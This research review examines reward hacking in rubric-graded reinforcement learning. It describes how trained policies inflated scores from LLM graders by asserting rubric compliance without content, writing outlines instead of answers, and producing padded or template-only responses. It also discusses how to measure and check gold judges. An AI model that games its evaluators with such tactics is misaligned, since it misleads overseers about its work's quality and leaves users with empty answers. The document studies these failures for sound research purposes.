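One prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution (the probability of each state of a physical system at a given temperature) for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the imitation-trained policy responded by describing a derivation. The published excerpt contains no formulas but includes the statements that the answer is "at least 7000 words long" and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." An answer of that length wouldn't have fit into the grader's 8,192-token context. The grader gave the response a perfect 1.000. The distilled policy's response to the same prompt included explicit formulas and scored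 0.648.

To find out how common this was, the researchers searched the responses for words and phrases that claimed correctness or compliance with the rubric. At step 600, the search flagged 75.2% of the imitation-trained policy's responses and 1.7% of the distilled policy's. They then regraded the flagged responses:

1. Qwen3-32B graded each response again, with instructions not to give credit for a bare claim and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met.
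2. The researchers removed the credit if the quotation was missing from the response, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.
3. They recalculated the score with the original weights. Responses without a flag kept their old scores.

The average score over all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.422 after the first step and to 0.404 after the second. Only the flagged responses' scores could change, so those fell by about 0.57 on average. The original grading also no longer distinguished between many responses, giving all eight full marks for 41.2% of the prompts.

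The phrase search can miss claims in unexpected wording, so those claims keep their credit, and it can flag a sound answer that discusses correctness. The same model graded both times, so the regraded scores may still contain some of its mistakes. The second grading was also stricter in general, because the grader had to find evidence for each content criterion. Wang, Shi and colleagues didn't regrade unflagged responses this way, which would have shown how much the stricter procedure lowers scores by itself.

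This also weakens the comparison with the distilled policy, whose average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Since 1.7% of its responses were flagged, its average could have fallen by at most 0.017, however poor those responses were.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini grade every response to a separate set of test prompts, with instructions to discount empty claims. On science, the imitation-trained policies scored 0.682 with 3 billion parameters and 0.815 with 7 billion, compared with 0.735 and 0.829 for the distilled policies. The order is the same, but the imitation-trained policies' scores are far above 0.404. These scores may come from earlier checkpoints, or the two judges may disagree about how much credit was undeserved. GPT-4o-mini's instructions allowed it to withdraw credit only if it was highly confident that a claim had replaced the requested content.

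Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the claims began with the larger model. It was instructed to maximize the rubric score, so it may have added assurances to otherwise good answers. The policy could have copied this habit, and reinforcement learning would then have strengthened it whenever the grader accepted an assurance as evidence. Unlike in ordinary training, the policy would already have had the habit when reinforcement learning began. In the CHERRL experiments, policies without such preparation took more than 450 steps to exploit a deliberate bonus for self-praise.

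### Outlines in place of answers

In another run, the researchers asked the larger model to use the rubric to write a complete answer and didn't mention maximizing the score. The policy trained on these answers learned a different shortcut, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself.

One prompt asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, which speeds up older hard disks by rearranging scattered files. The response told the reader to discuss how defragmentation affects performance, give a quantitative example and "provide a final answer". It included neither the explanation nor the example, but the grader gave it 30 points out of 30.

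The researchers flagged responses with at least five bullet points that began with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896, this rule flagged 42.6% of responses. Regrading lowered the policy's average from 0.677 to 0.362, a drop of about 0.74 per flagged response. Since scores on these rubrics can't be negative, the flagged responses must have averaged at least 0.74 before regrading, and the others at most 0.63. The grader had therefore been scoring outlines higher than other responses. Some flagged responses may have been legitimate advice, because a good answer to a practical question can also consist of instructions.

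An outline of this kind lists the subject of each criterion but gives no information about it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' taxonomy, it would probably count as a topic-only match. Both runs used the same grader, so changing the larger model's instructions affected which shortcut the policy learned but didn't make the grader better at detecting missing content.

### Headings, placeholders and the length limit

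Yang and colleagues found that, late in their Rubric Dropout experiments, the policy trained without dropout produced templates consisting largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In an invented example, a "Limitations" section might contain only the entries "Methodological limitations" and "Practical limitations". A grader that checks for a discussion of limitations may accept it.

The policy's output also became more predictable. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, and a policy that keeps repeating a template has low entropy. Between steps 300 and 600 of the science runs, average entropy was 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with ordinary dropout and 0.356 when the researchers dropped similar criteria together.

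Some rubrics require templates, so not all the credit for them is a grading error. In the rubric for the question about nursemaid's elbow, one criterion requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", another requires two medical names for the condition to appear at least twice each, and a third requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A strict judge would have to give credit for some of this formatting and repetition. The same rubric rewards a brief answer, so the policy can't easily satisfy every criterion.

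Yang and colleagues compared how often the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, accepted different kinds of criteria at step 600. The table shows acceptance rates in percent, and differences in percentage points, for the 8-billion-parameter policies. Context awareness is part of clinical content.

| Kind of criterion | No dropout | 50% dropout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: clinical content | 50.2 | 54.1 | +3.9 |
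| Medicine: context awareness | 31.3 | 44.0 | +12.7 |
| Medicine: communication | 35.4 | 35.9 | +0.5 |
| Science: comparison | 41.9 | 55.9 | +14.0 |
| Science: limitation | 52.4 | 64.8 | +12.4 |
| Science: impact | 48.9 | 58.0 | +9.1 |
| Science: example | 59.5 | 63.4 | +3.9 |
| Science: citation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Science: other | 50.9 | 55.5 | +4.6 |

Apart from citations, which neither policy could supply, the acceptance rate without dropout was lowest for context awareness in medicine and comparisons in science, and dropout helped most with these two. Both require content specific to the question, such as how two methods differ, which a general template can't provide. Yang and colleagues infer that quality declines first on such demanding criteria.

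However, the table covers only one training step, so it can't show which kinds of criteria declined first. The pattern is also less consistent for the 4-billion-parameter policies. With 50% dropout, their acceptance rate rose by only 0.5 points on context awareness and fell by 1 point on comparisons. With 30% dropout, it rose by 6.4 points on comparisons but fell by 7.3 points on context awareness.

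The length limit further complicates the science results. Late in training without dropout, every science response reached the limit, so some may have been cut off before their conclusions. The gold judge would then be right to reject criteria that the missing text might have met. Some of the decline in the gold score could therefore come from unfinished answers rather than empty headings. The criterion that He and colleagues added about the last sentence addresses the same problem.

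### Length and padding

Long answers were already a known problem in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. Rubrics add another incentive for length, because each point added to an answer may satisfy another criterion.

The grader partly determines how much longer a policy's answers become. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the average response became 4.1 times as long under the weak grader and 2.8 times as long under the strong one. In the science runs, it became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. The rubrics and training settings were the same, so a more lenient grader seems to encourage longer answers, although each combination had only one run. The untrained policy's medical answers averaged about 2,100 characters, so a fourfold increase would bring them close to the 2,000-token limit.

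The researchers also tracked how length and scores changed together on individual prompts across checkpoints in the medical run with the strong grader. Comparing different prompts would be misleading because hard prompts tend to have lower scores and more errors, which can hide any tendency for errors to increase as scores rise.

Within prompts, response length correlated with the score on criteria that require something to be present (0.53) but had almost no correlation with the score on criteria that require a fault to be absent. Among the presence criteria, length correlated more strongly with safety disclaimers (0.42) than with style and communication (0.11). These correlations don't show that graders made errors, because a longer answer can include more of what a rubric requires.

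In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the reward to discourage padding. They call the usual rubric score *recall* because it measures how much of the required content a response covers. They added *precision*, the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

To judge necessity, the grader identifies which sentences help to meet each criterion. Each criterion has one point to divide equally among its sentences, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the grader sets for the response. If four sentences make the same point, each receives only a quarter of a point from that criterion, so repetition makes a sentence less likely to count. With *P* for precision, *C* for recall and β for the importance of recall relative to precision, the reward is

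$$R=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2P+C}$$

In an invented example, a response of 20 sentences covers 80% of a rubric, but only 5 of its sentences are necessary and correct. Its precision is 0.25, and with β = 1 its reward is 0.38. A response of 8 sentences covers 70% of the rubric, and 6 of its sentences are necessary and correct, so its precision is 0.75 and its reward is 0.72. The new reward ranks the shorter response well above the longer one, reversing their order under the ordinary rubric score.

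The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same medical data as Mahmoud and colleagues. Under the ordinary rubric reward, recall soon leveled off while precision kept falling. GPT-5.4, comparing whole responses without a rubric, preferred the trained policy to the untrained one only 10.6% of the time. Under the new reward, that figure rose to 68.0%, and the policy covered about as much of the rubric with responses shorter by a factor of 2.6. On HealthBench, the new reward raised the win rate from 22.1% to 74.1%.

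This shows that a policy can keep its rubric score without most of the additional text. But the reward also penalizes false sentences, so the judge may have preferred the new answers for being more accurate rather than shorter. GPT-5.4 also had Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which include conciseness among the qualities to rate, but Ryu and colleagues report that the preference persisted with other instructions.

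Candidate graders agreed with stronger models fairly well on factual correctness but only moderately on necessity. Graders may therefore be worse at recognizing superfluous sentences than false ones.

Training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to follow complex instructions, using prompts from He and colleagues' benchmark. The policy's average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its responses shrank by 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The rubrics had only about seven criteria each, and the benchmark's instructions include length limits and content to avoid, so extra text can easily break a rule. No separate gold judge scored the responses, so the results don't show whether the shorter answers were better in other ways.

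Better judges can favor length too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested policies trained with their method, RubricArmor, and with a rival, ChasingTail, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared whole responses. The benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both responses were equally long. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ChasingTail's rubrics raised its plain win rate by 12.3 points but its length-controlled rate by only 3.0. With RubricArmor's rubrics, the gains were 11.9 and 4.7 points.

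Length therefore seems to account for most of that policy's apparent improvement, but controlling for length made almost no difference to either method's gain for the 3-billion-parameter version. Whether a judge rewards or penalizes long answers depends on the task and on its instructions, so a disagreement about length may reflect different standards rather than a mistake by the grader.

### Which features cause the disagreement?

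Changing the reward can show why a policy writes in a certain way. Self-evaluations returned when He and colleagues removed two criteria, and answers became shorter when Ryu and colleagues rewarded precision. But neither experiment shows how much self-evaluations or length influence the grader's verdicts. To measure that, a researcher would have to vary one of these features in otherwise identical responses, then have both the grader and a better judge score each version.

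Fan and Yoon's edits come close to this test for missing content. GPT-4o-mini usually still credited a criterion after another model had removed what the criterion required. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* similarly reports that adding a bare mention of an item raised the reward for medical answers.

The evidence on compliance claims and outlines is less direct, because Wang, Shi and colleagues changed the grader's instructions but not the responses. The large drop in scores strongly suggests that the grader had credited absent content. But it doesn't prove that the claims caused this, since the grader might have given a vague answer just as much credit without them. Researchers could easily test this by deleting the claims from the saved responses and regrading those responses with the original instructions.

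The evidence on templates is mainly that they appear in the same late period as heavy over-crediting. Dropout reduced the over-crediting and kept the output more varied, but it altered the whole reward, not only the headings. The role of length is also uncertain. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the response limit barely improved appropriateness. Length may matter mostly because it gives a policy room for repetition, partial answers and more errors.

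## Where has agreement held steady during training?

The most thorough check of a grader that stayed reliable comes from mathematics, where every response can be checked against an answer key with almost no effort. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO on 5,584 problems. The reward was the probability that a response's final answer was correct, as estimated by a 26-billion-parameter grader from the company FuturixAI that had no access to the key. The researchers also recorded whether each response was correct according to the key, but did not use this in training.

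### A grader checked on every response

Each training step had 32 problems with eight responses each, so a 100-step run produced 25,600 responses with both a proxy score and a gold judgment. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers throughout the run, so the grader was slightly too strict and didn't become more lenient with training.

Because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, the researchers also measured how well the grader separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

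$$\text{AUROC}=P(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

Here *s*⁺ is the score of a correct answer and *s*⁻ the score of a wrong one. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three wrong ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six correct–wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect grader gets 1. Agnihotri and Kapoor's grader reached 0.956.

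That figure pools all 100 steps, so it can't show whether the grader got better or worse during the run. It also compares answers to different problems. A grader that could only tell easy problems from hard ones would still score well above 0.5, because most answers to easy problems are correct, but it would be useless to GRPO, which compares answers to the same problem. In a stricter test, limited to groups with one correct answer out of eight, the grader ranked that answer highest 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

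The policy got better at mathematics. Its accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward and 72.8% when rewards were random. Its answers became about a quarter longer, but so did those of the policy rewarded using the answer key, so the extra length doesn't suggest that the policy was exploiting the grader.

The grader did less well in a second experiment, a 50-step run on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed. It was overconfident, giving answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct when only 17% were. But the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training. It also accepted 65% of correct answers, which implies that its yes-or-no verdicts matched the answer key about 86% of the time. The policy's accuracy on the held-out problems rose by 1.9 points, compared with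 3.1 when the key supplied the reward.

These runs were short. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the policy had written nearly ten times as many responses as in these runs. After 25,600 responses, the gold score in that run had not yet fallen. But a decline can also appear in a short run. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the fall in appropriateness had happened by 25,600 responses.

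The type of task probably matters too. A mathematics grader gives one verdict on one final answer, so an extra heading or a list of related topics doesn't raise the score unless it makes a wrong answer look right. A medical rubric may require 30 verdicts, and an extra sentence can change many of them. An answer key also checks only the result, so it can't detect whether explanations have become padded or confusing, which judges of open-ended answers often object to.

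*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* shows that a policy can exploit a weak grader even when the answer is checkable. Agnihotri and Kapoor's grader was about 15 times the size of their policy, and they say they can't rule out that much of the benefit came from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. They trained only one policy per reward.

### Research plans that experts preferred

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) hired human experts for an open-ended task in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans, using goals and ten-item rubrics that a language model had extracted from published papers. The grader was a frozen copy of the model from before this training. It credited a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan followed seven general guidelines on matters such as specificity and cost. Plans longer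 than 750 words received a penalty equal to the reward for a perfect rubric score.

The researchers then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the untrained and trained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal and had 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question put to the experts | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
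| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound experiments | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts' average overall rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This is good evidence that a rubric reward can produce gains that experts recognize, but it doesn't show that the grader stayed reliable, because the experts saw only the checkpoint from step 100 and not later plans, which contained more superfluous detail. In the same run, the grader's scores kept rising, but from about step 120 scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, no longer kept pace. Goel and colleagues used this comparison to help choose the earlier checkpoint.

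During training, the grader's scores for cost and effort efficiency improved while Claude's scores got worse. This disagreement matched the experts' complaints that the trained model's plans were less feasible. A developer could have found this weakness by checking each guideline's score separately, even while the overall score was still improving.

A panel of three leading models also scored the trained policies higher on machine learning, medicine and a mixture of other sciences. Experts judged only the machine-learning plans. On those plans, the panel's majority agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus (Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the panel's scores are more useful for comparing averages than for judging a particular plan.

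### A distilled policy with few false claims

Wang, Shi and colleagues found little sign of exploitation in the policy they prepared by on-policy distillation. Its average score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 on regrading, and a similar comparison for answer outlines also showed little change.

However, the researchers regraded only the 1.7% of the distilled policy's responses that their search had flagged, so any drop was bound to be small. The comparison shows that the policy rarely made these claims, but it doesn't show whether the grader judged the rest of the policy's text correctly.

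Unlike the regrading, the separate test with GPT-4o-mini covered every response. On science, reinforcement learning raised the distilled policies' scores by 0.093 at 3 billion parameters and 0.124 at 7 billion. But it also raised the imitation-trained policies' scores, by 0.076 and 0.133 respectively, even though imitation training had led to the false claims. A rising score from this judge therefore can't rule out exploitation. GPT-4o-mini also over-credited heavily as a grader in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, although with different instructions.

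### An expert-guided rubric for search queries

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite questions as search queries. A fixed search system retrieved passages for each query, and a fixed language model used them to answer the question. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned this feedback into a rubric with four criteria: whether a rewrite kept the question's meaning, named the key entities, was specific enough and was well formed.

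The rubric supplied 15% to 45% of the reward, and the rest came from a formula that checked the retrieved passages for the correct answer. Two language models not used in training were given the correct answer but no rubric and rated the final answers from 0 to 1. Adding the rubric to the reward raised the average rating from 0.743 to 0.755 when the system retrieved three passages, and from 0.753 to 0.762 when it retrieved ten. These gains are small, but both models gave higher average ratings when the reward included the rubric, at every weight the researchers tried.

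The retrieval results show the same pattern. The correct answer appeared in the top three passages for 71.9% of the original questions. That share was the same after training on the retrieval formula alone and reached 74.0% at best with the rubric.

This is a mild test of a rubric grader, because most of the reward depended on known answers. Also, a query that only looks good to the grader won't help the search system find the right passage. The rubric-free judges compared only finished runs with different rewards, so their ratings can't show whether the rubric grader became less accurate during training.

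### A smaller gain from a second judge

*Autorubric* provides ambiguous evidence. It trained its policy with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, then checked the gain with GPT-5.4-mini on the same 81 validation prompts.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Policy at step 25 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Gain | +0.039 | +0.023 |
| Responses with full marks | 21, then 30 | 25, then 26 |

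The smaller gain could mean that the policy had partly learned to write responses that Gemini in particular scores highly. But the two judges graded different responses, because the researchers generated new ones for the second test. The published effect sizes imply standard errors of about 0.017 and 0.020 for the two gains, so the 0.016 difference between them could easily be chance. GPT-5.4-mini's result is also compatible with no gain.

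The researchers chose step 25 because it had the highest score of ten checkpoints on these same 81 prompts, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. So new responses would probably have shown a smaller gain even with Gemini as the judge. Having GPT-5.4-mini grade the original responses would remove this ambiguity.

By step 45, Gemini's score had fallen to 0.629, well below the starting level. Training had gone wrong, but this wasn't typical reward hacking, in which the proxy reward keeps rising. The second judge scored only the untrained policy and step 25, so we don't know whether the two judges would have agreed about the later decline.

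### What separates these runs from those that diverged?

Grader accuracy has the best experimental support as an explanation for steady agreement. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the grader, and the exploitation rate rose with the weak grader but not with the strong one. However, the two graders also differed in ways other than accuracy.

A grader's accuracy before training doesn't fully predict how well it will work during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. In another experiment they describe, policies exploited judges of every size that gave verdicts without reasoning first. Policies trained against judges that did reason learned to write text that fooled both those judges and the gold judge. Two judges can therefore agree throughout training because they make the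 same mistake.

The effect of training length is visible within single runs, such as those of Yang and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues, where the grader and other settings stay fixed. Comparing different studies is harder because their settings differ. Bansal and colleagues trained on 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, or about 630,000 outputs, but each output was a short query. They also used a KL penalty of 0.1, a hundred times the coefficient in Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs.

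A strong KL penalty may have kept Bansal and colleagues' policy from drifting, but they didn't test this. Studies that varied the penalty had different results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty prevented most of the loss of appropriateness. Goel and colleagues found the opposite with a 4-billion-parameter policy. After 200 steps, Claude's score was 29.7% without a penalty and 23.3% with one, compared with 12.0% before training.

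Wang, Shi and colleagues varied the starting policy while keeping the grader and reinforcement learning settings the same. Their results suggest that how a policy is prepared before reinforcement learning affects which shortcuts it learns. They don't establish why, but the cause could be the imitation itself or the content of the imitated answers.

How much the task matters is mostly conjecture. The writing policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* improved under the same kind of reward that harmed medical answers, but the writing and medical rubrics differed as well as the tasks. No study here has trained the same policy with the same grader on tasks that differ only in whether they have an answer key.

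Some graders may also seem reliable because the policy hasn't learned to exploit their weaknesses. In two of the eight CHERRL runs with a deliberate bias, Wang, Hao and colleagues saw no exploitation, even though the bias was present throughout.

### Which runs get a second check?

Published runs are a poor guide to how often graders become unreliable, because researchers who study reward hacking look for conditions in which it appears. Mahmoud and colleagues deliberately included a weak grader, and Yang and colleagues trained well past the peak of the gold score. These choices make sense for studying how a decline happens.

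Many papers on rubric rewards never check the grader against another judge during training. *Rubric-Grounded RL* acknowledges this gap. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that the technical reports on DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 describe rewards from language models without reporting whether the judges' scores are calibrated. Agreement in such runs may have held steady or fallen unnoticed.

Published checks could misrepresent how often runs diverge. Suppose 100 teams train policies and 20 of the runs diverge. If 10 of those 20 teams check their grader and publish the result, but only 5 of the other 80 do, two-thirds of the published checks will show divergence, although only a fifth of all runs diverged. If teams tend to publish only checks that find no divergence, it will look rarer than it is.

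Agnihotri and Kapoor reduced this problem by stating their hypotheses before the reinforcement-learning runs, including that the grader would stay calibrated. But they were testing their own reward method in a single domain. To estimate how often graders fail in practice, researchers would need to choose a range of ordinary training runs in advance, re-judge each at fixed checkpoints, and publish every result.

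## How well do the gold judgments themselves stand in for experts?

In most of the rubric studies, "the answers got worse" means that another language model scored them lower. That model's errors could grow as the policy changes, which would look like a loss of quality. Ruling this out requires human judgments of responses from the trained policies, and the studies have almost none.

### What the human checks covered

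Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with pass/fail labels from medical and science experts, using 100 prompts and about 3,200 labels in each field. They report macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for "met" verdicts and one for "not met" verdicts. For either kind,

$$F_1=\frac{2T}{2T+J+E}$$

where *T* counts the verdicts of that kind that the judge and the expert share, *J* those that only the judge gives and *E* those that only the expert gives. On a scale of 0 to 100, a judge that guessed at random, but passed as many criteria as the experts, would score about 50.

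| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Whole panel, "not met" only if all three reject | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel members scored 3 to 7 points higher than the weak grader, which supports using the panel to check it. But the strong grader scored as well as the panel members, so these labels give no reason to trust the panel over the strong grader when the two disagree, as they did on about 8% of verdicts before training. The panel could therefore have been wrong to reject some of the new credits under the strong grader.

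Combining the three members' verdicts did not increase agreement with the experts. The members may share many of their errors, although noisy expert labels or a poor voting rule could also explain the result.

The responses in this test came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the rubrics differed from those used in training. As Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, the test shows that the panel is a competent rubric grader in general. It doesn't measure how well the panel grades a policy after hundreds of steps of training against GPT-4o-mini.

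*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checked its gold judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against 60,896 physician labels published with HealthBench. The labels cover 29,511 pairs of a response and a criterion. The judge's macro-F1 score was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. HealthBench's own paper reports 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. The judge therefore matched a physician nearly as well as another physician would. But 0.65 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so physicians often disagreed with each other about these criteria.

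The judge scored lowest on the complex responses theme, at 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the physicians. If that theme is hard because its answers are long and involved, the judge may be least reliable on the kind of text the trained policies wrote.

HealthBench's labels cover the kind of criteria the appropriateness score is based on. But HealthBench appeared in 2025, before the researchers trained their policies, so none of the labeled responses can have come from those policies.

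Yang and colleagues report no human check of their gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to write prompts and rubrics together, tested the same model. Human annotators reviewed a stratified sample of 100 verdicts on rubric criteria, and the researchers compared five judges with the annotators' decisions.

| Judge | Agreement with annotators | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused |
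|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 25 | 0 |

Judges with similar agreement rates made opposite mistakes. Zhang and colleagues note that seeing the judges' labels and reasoning may have biased the annotators' own decisions towards those of the judges.

The published kappa values imply that the annotators credited about 42 of the 100 criteria. Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, credited only 24 of those 42. If it made errors at the same rates in Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter medical run, its pass rate of 48.7% at step 600 would correspond to a human pass rate of about 85%. That is close to the training grader's 87.7%, so almost the whole gap between the training grader and the gold judge would disappear. The error rates probably don't carry over exactly,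 since the sample was small and came from a different kind of task, but the gold judge's strictness could explain much of the gap.

Goel and colleagues are a partial exception because they compared their panel with experts on a trained policy's research plans, but only at one checkpoint.

### When a biased judge can bend the curve

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge can't make its curve fall while the grader's curve rises. This also holds for a judge with fixed error rates, although such a judge does more than shift the curve up or down. Let *q* be the share of criteria that an expert would credit, *m* the share of those that the gold judge misses, and *c* the share of the others that it wrongly credits. The gold judge's pass rate is then

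$$G=q(1-m)+(1-q)c=c+(1-m-c)\,q$$

As long as *m* and *c* stay constant and add up to less than one, *G* rises and falls with *q*, but by a smaller amount. With a strict but steady judge that has the error rates from the *QUBRIC* sample, a true decline of 10 points would appear as a decline of about 5.5.

The argument fails if *m* or *c* changes during training, as Yang and colleagues accept. Answer length, for example, could cause such a change. In the invented example below, a policy's answers get longer and slightly better. The gold judge wrongly credits 4% of unmet criteria throughout, but it penalizes length by missing more of the criteria that long answers meet. The training grader misses 2% of met criteria and credits 40% of unmet ones throughout.

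| Words per answer | Expert pass rate | Met criteria the gold judge refuses | Gold pass rate | Grader's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 10% | 47.0% | 69.0% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 15% | 47.7% | 71.3% |
| 1,500 | 56% | 20% | 46.6% | 72.5% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 25% | 44.5% | 73.1% |

The policy improved at every checkpoint, and the grader's error rates never changed. The gold curve still rises, peaks and falls while the grader's curve keeps climbing, which is the usual sign of overoptimization. If the gold judge had kept marking only 10% of met criteria as unmet, its final pass rate would have been 53.0% and the gap between the curves would have narrowed.

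Real judges differ in how they respond to length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared policies that wrote longer and shorter answers. Halving the response limit under the weighted-sum reward lowered coverage by 2.8 points according to the judge Doubao-lite, but by only 0.7 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored the same responses. These figures come from one policy of each kind.

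Halving the length limit barely changed that study's fall in appropriateness, so length is unlikely to explain it. Coverage also rose under the same gold judge, so the judge can't simply have missed more of everything in long answers.

Yang and colleagues are less able to rule out this explanation. The empty templates in their late responses are consistent with a real loss of quality, but the late science responses had also grown to the length limit, so they differed from early ones in length as well as content.

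A simple experiment would help separate the two. Researchers could pad responses from an early checkpoint with harmless text until they are as long as those from a late checkpoint, then have the gold judge grade the padded and original versions. If the padding lowered the pass rate on criteria unrelated to brevity, part of the decline would be the judge's error.

A changing judge can also hide a real decline. If the gold judge starts to accept the same empty templates as the grader, *c* rises and the gold curve stays high while the answers get worse.

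### Opposite verdicts on the same science answers

Two gold judges can also disagree about whether training helped at all. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared answers from the untrained model with answers from policies trained on the weighted sum. Neither judge had a rubric. Both judged the same 300 pairs in each domain, 100 for each of three policies, and judged every pair in both orders.

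| Domain and judge | Prefers untrained | Tie or inconsistent | Prefers trained | Untrained wins, decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 136 | 93 | 71 | 65.7% |
| Medicine, GPT-5.6-luna | 229 | 55 | 16 | 93.6% |
| Science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35 | 262 | 1.2% |
| Science, GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 134 | 15 | 90.3% |

The last column averages the rates for the three policies and leaves out pairs without a consistent winner. Leaving those pairs out exaggerates the conflict in science, because GPT-5.6-luna reached no consistent preference on 45% of the pairs. Even with them included, it preferred the untrained model in half of all pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1%.

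The judges apparently differed over how much length a more complete answer can justify. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's separate verdicts on the same answers support this. Among the pairs in which it preferred the trained policy, it rated that policy's answers free of unhelpful or repeated material at most 1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model's. Its average scores across four such criteria were 12 to 13 points lower for the trained policies than for the untrained model. The same judge can therefore report a gain or a loss on the same answers, depending on whether researchers ask for an overall preference or separate verdicts.

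No scientists took part, so it is unclear which judge they would agree with. A specialist looking for an overview could value the extra coverage, but someone with a narrow question might not.

The judges also disagree about ProRubric, the proposed remedy. In medicine, the untrained model beat the ProRubric policies in 33.1% of decided pairs according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and in 80.2% according to GPT-5.6-luna. We therefore can't tell from these judges whether training with ProRubric made medical answers better or worse overall.

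The two judges agreed more closely when they applied the physicians' written criteria, ranking eleven models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.84). GPT-5.6-luna was much stricter, but both judges' scores roughly halved after training with the weighted sum. The fall in medical appropriateness is therefore better supported than any claim about overall quality in science.

### Unanimous panels and related judges

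A panel's voting rule can magnify small changes in its members' strictness. Suppose three judges each independently miss 10% of the criteria that a response meets, and this rate later rises to 15%. The table shows the share of met criteria that receive credit under each rule.

| Rule | 10% missed by each judge | 15% missed by each judge | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90.0% | 85.0% | 5.0 |
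| Majority of three | 97.2% | 93.9% | 3.3 |
| All three must accept | 72.9% | 61.4% | 11.5 |

Mahmoud and colleagues score their panel by the unanimous rule. On the same assumptions, each judge's miss rate would only have to rise from 10% to about 11.5% to lower the panel's medical score by 1.9 points, the amount it lost late in training under the weak grader. Unanimity has less effect when judges make the same errors, and the panel members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of verdicts before training, so the true effect is probably smaller. Even so, a 2-point decline is small enough that a rise in the judges' miss rate can't be ruled out as the cause.

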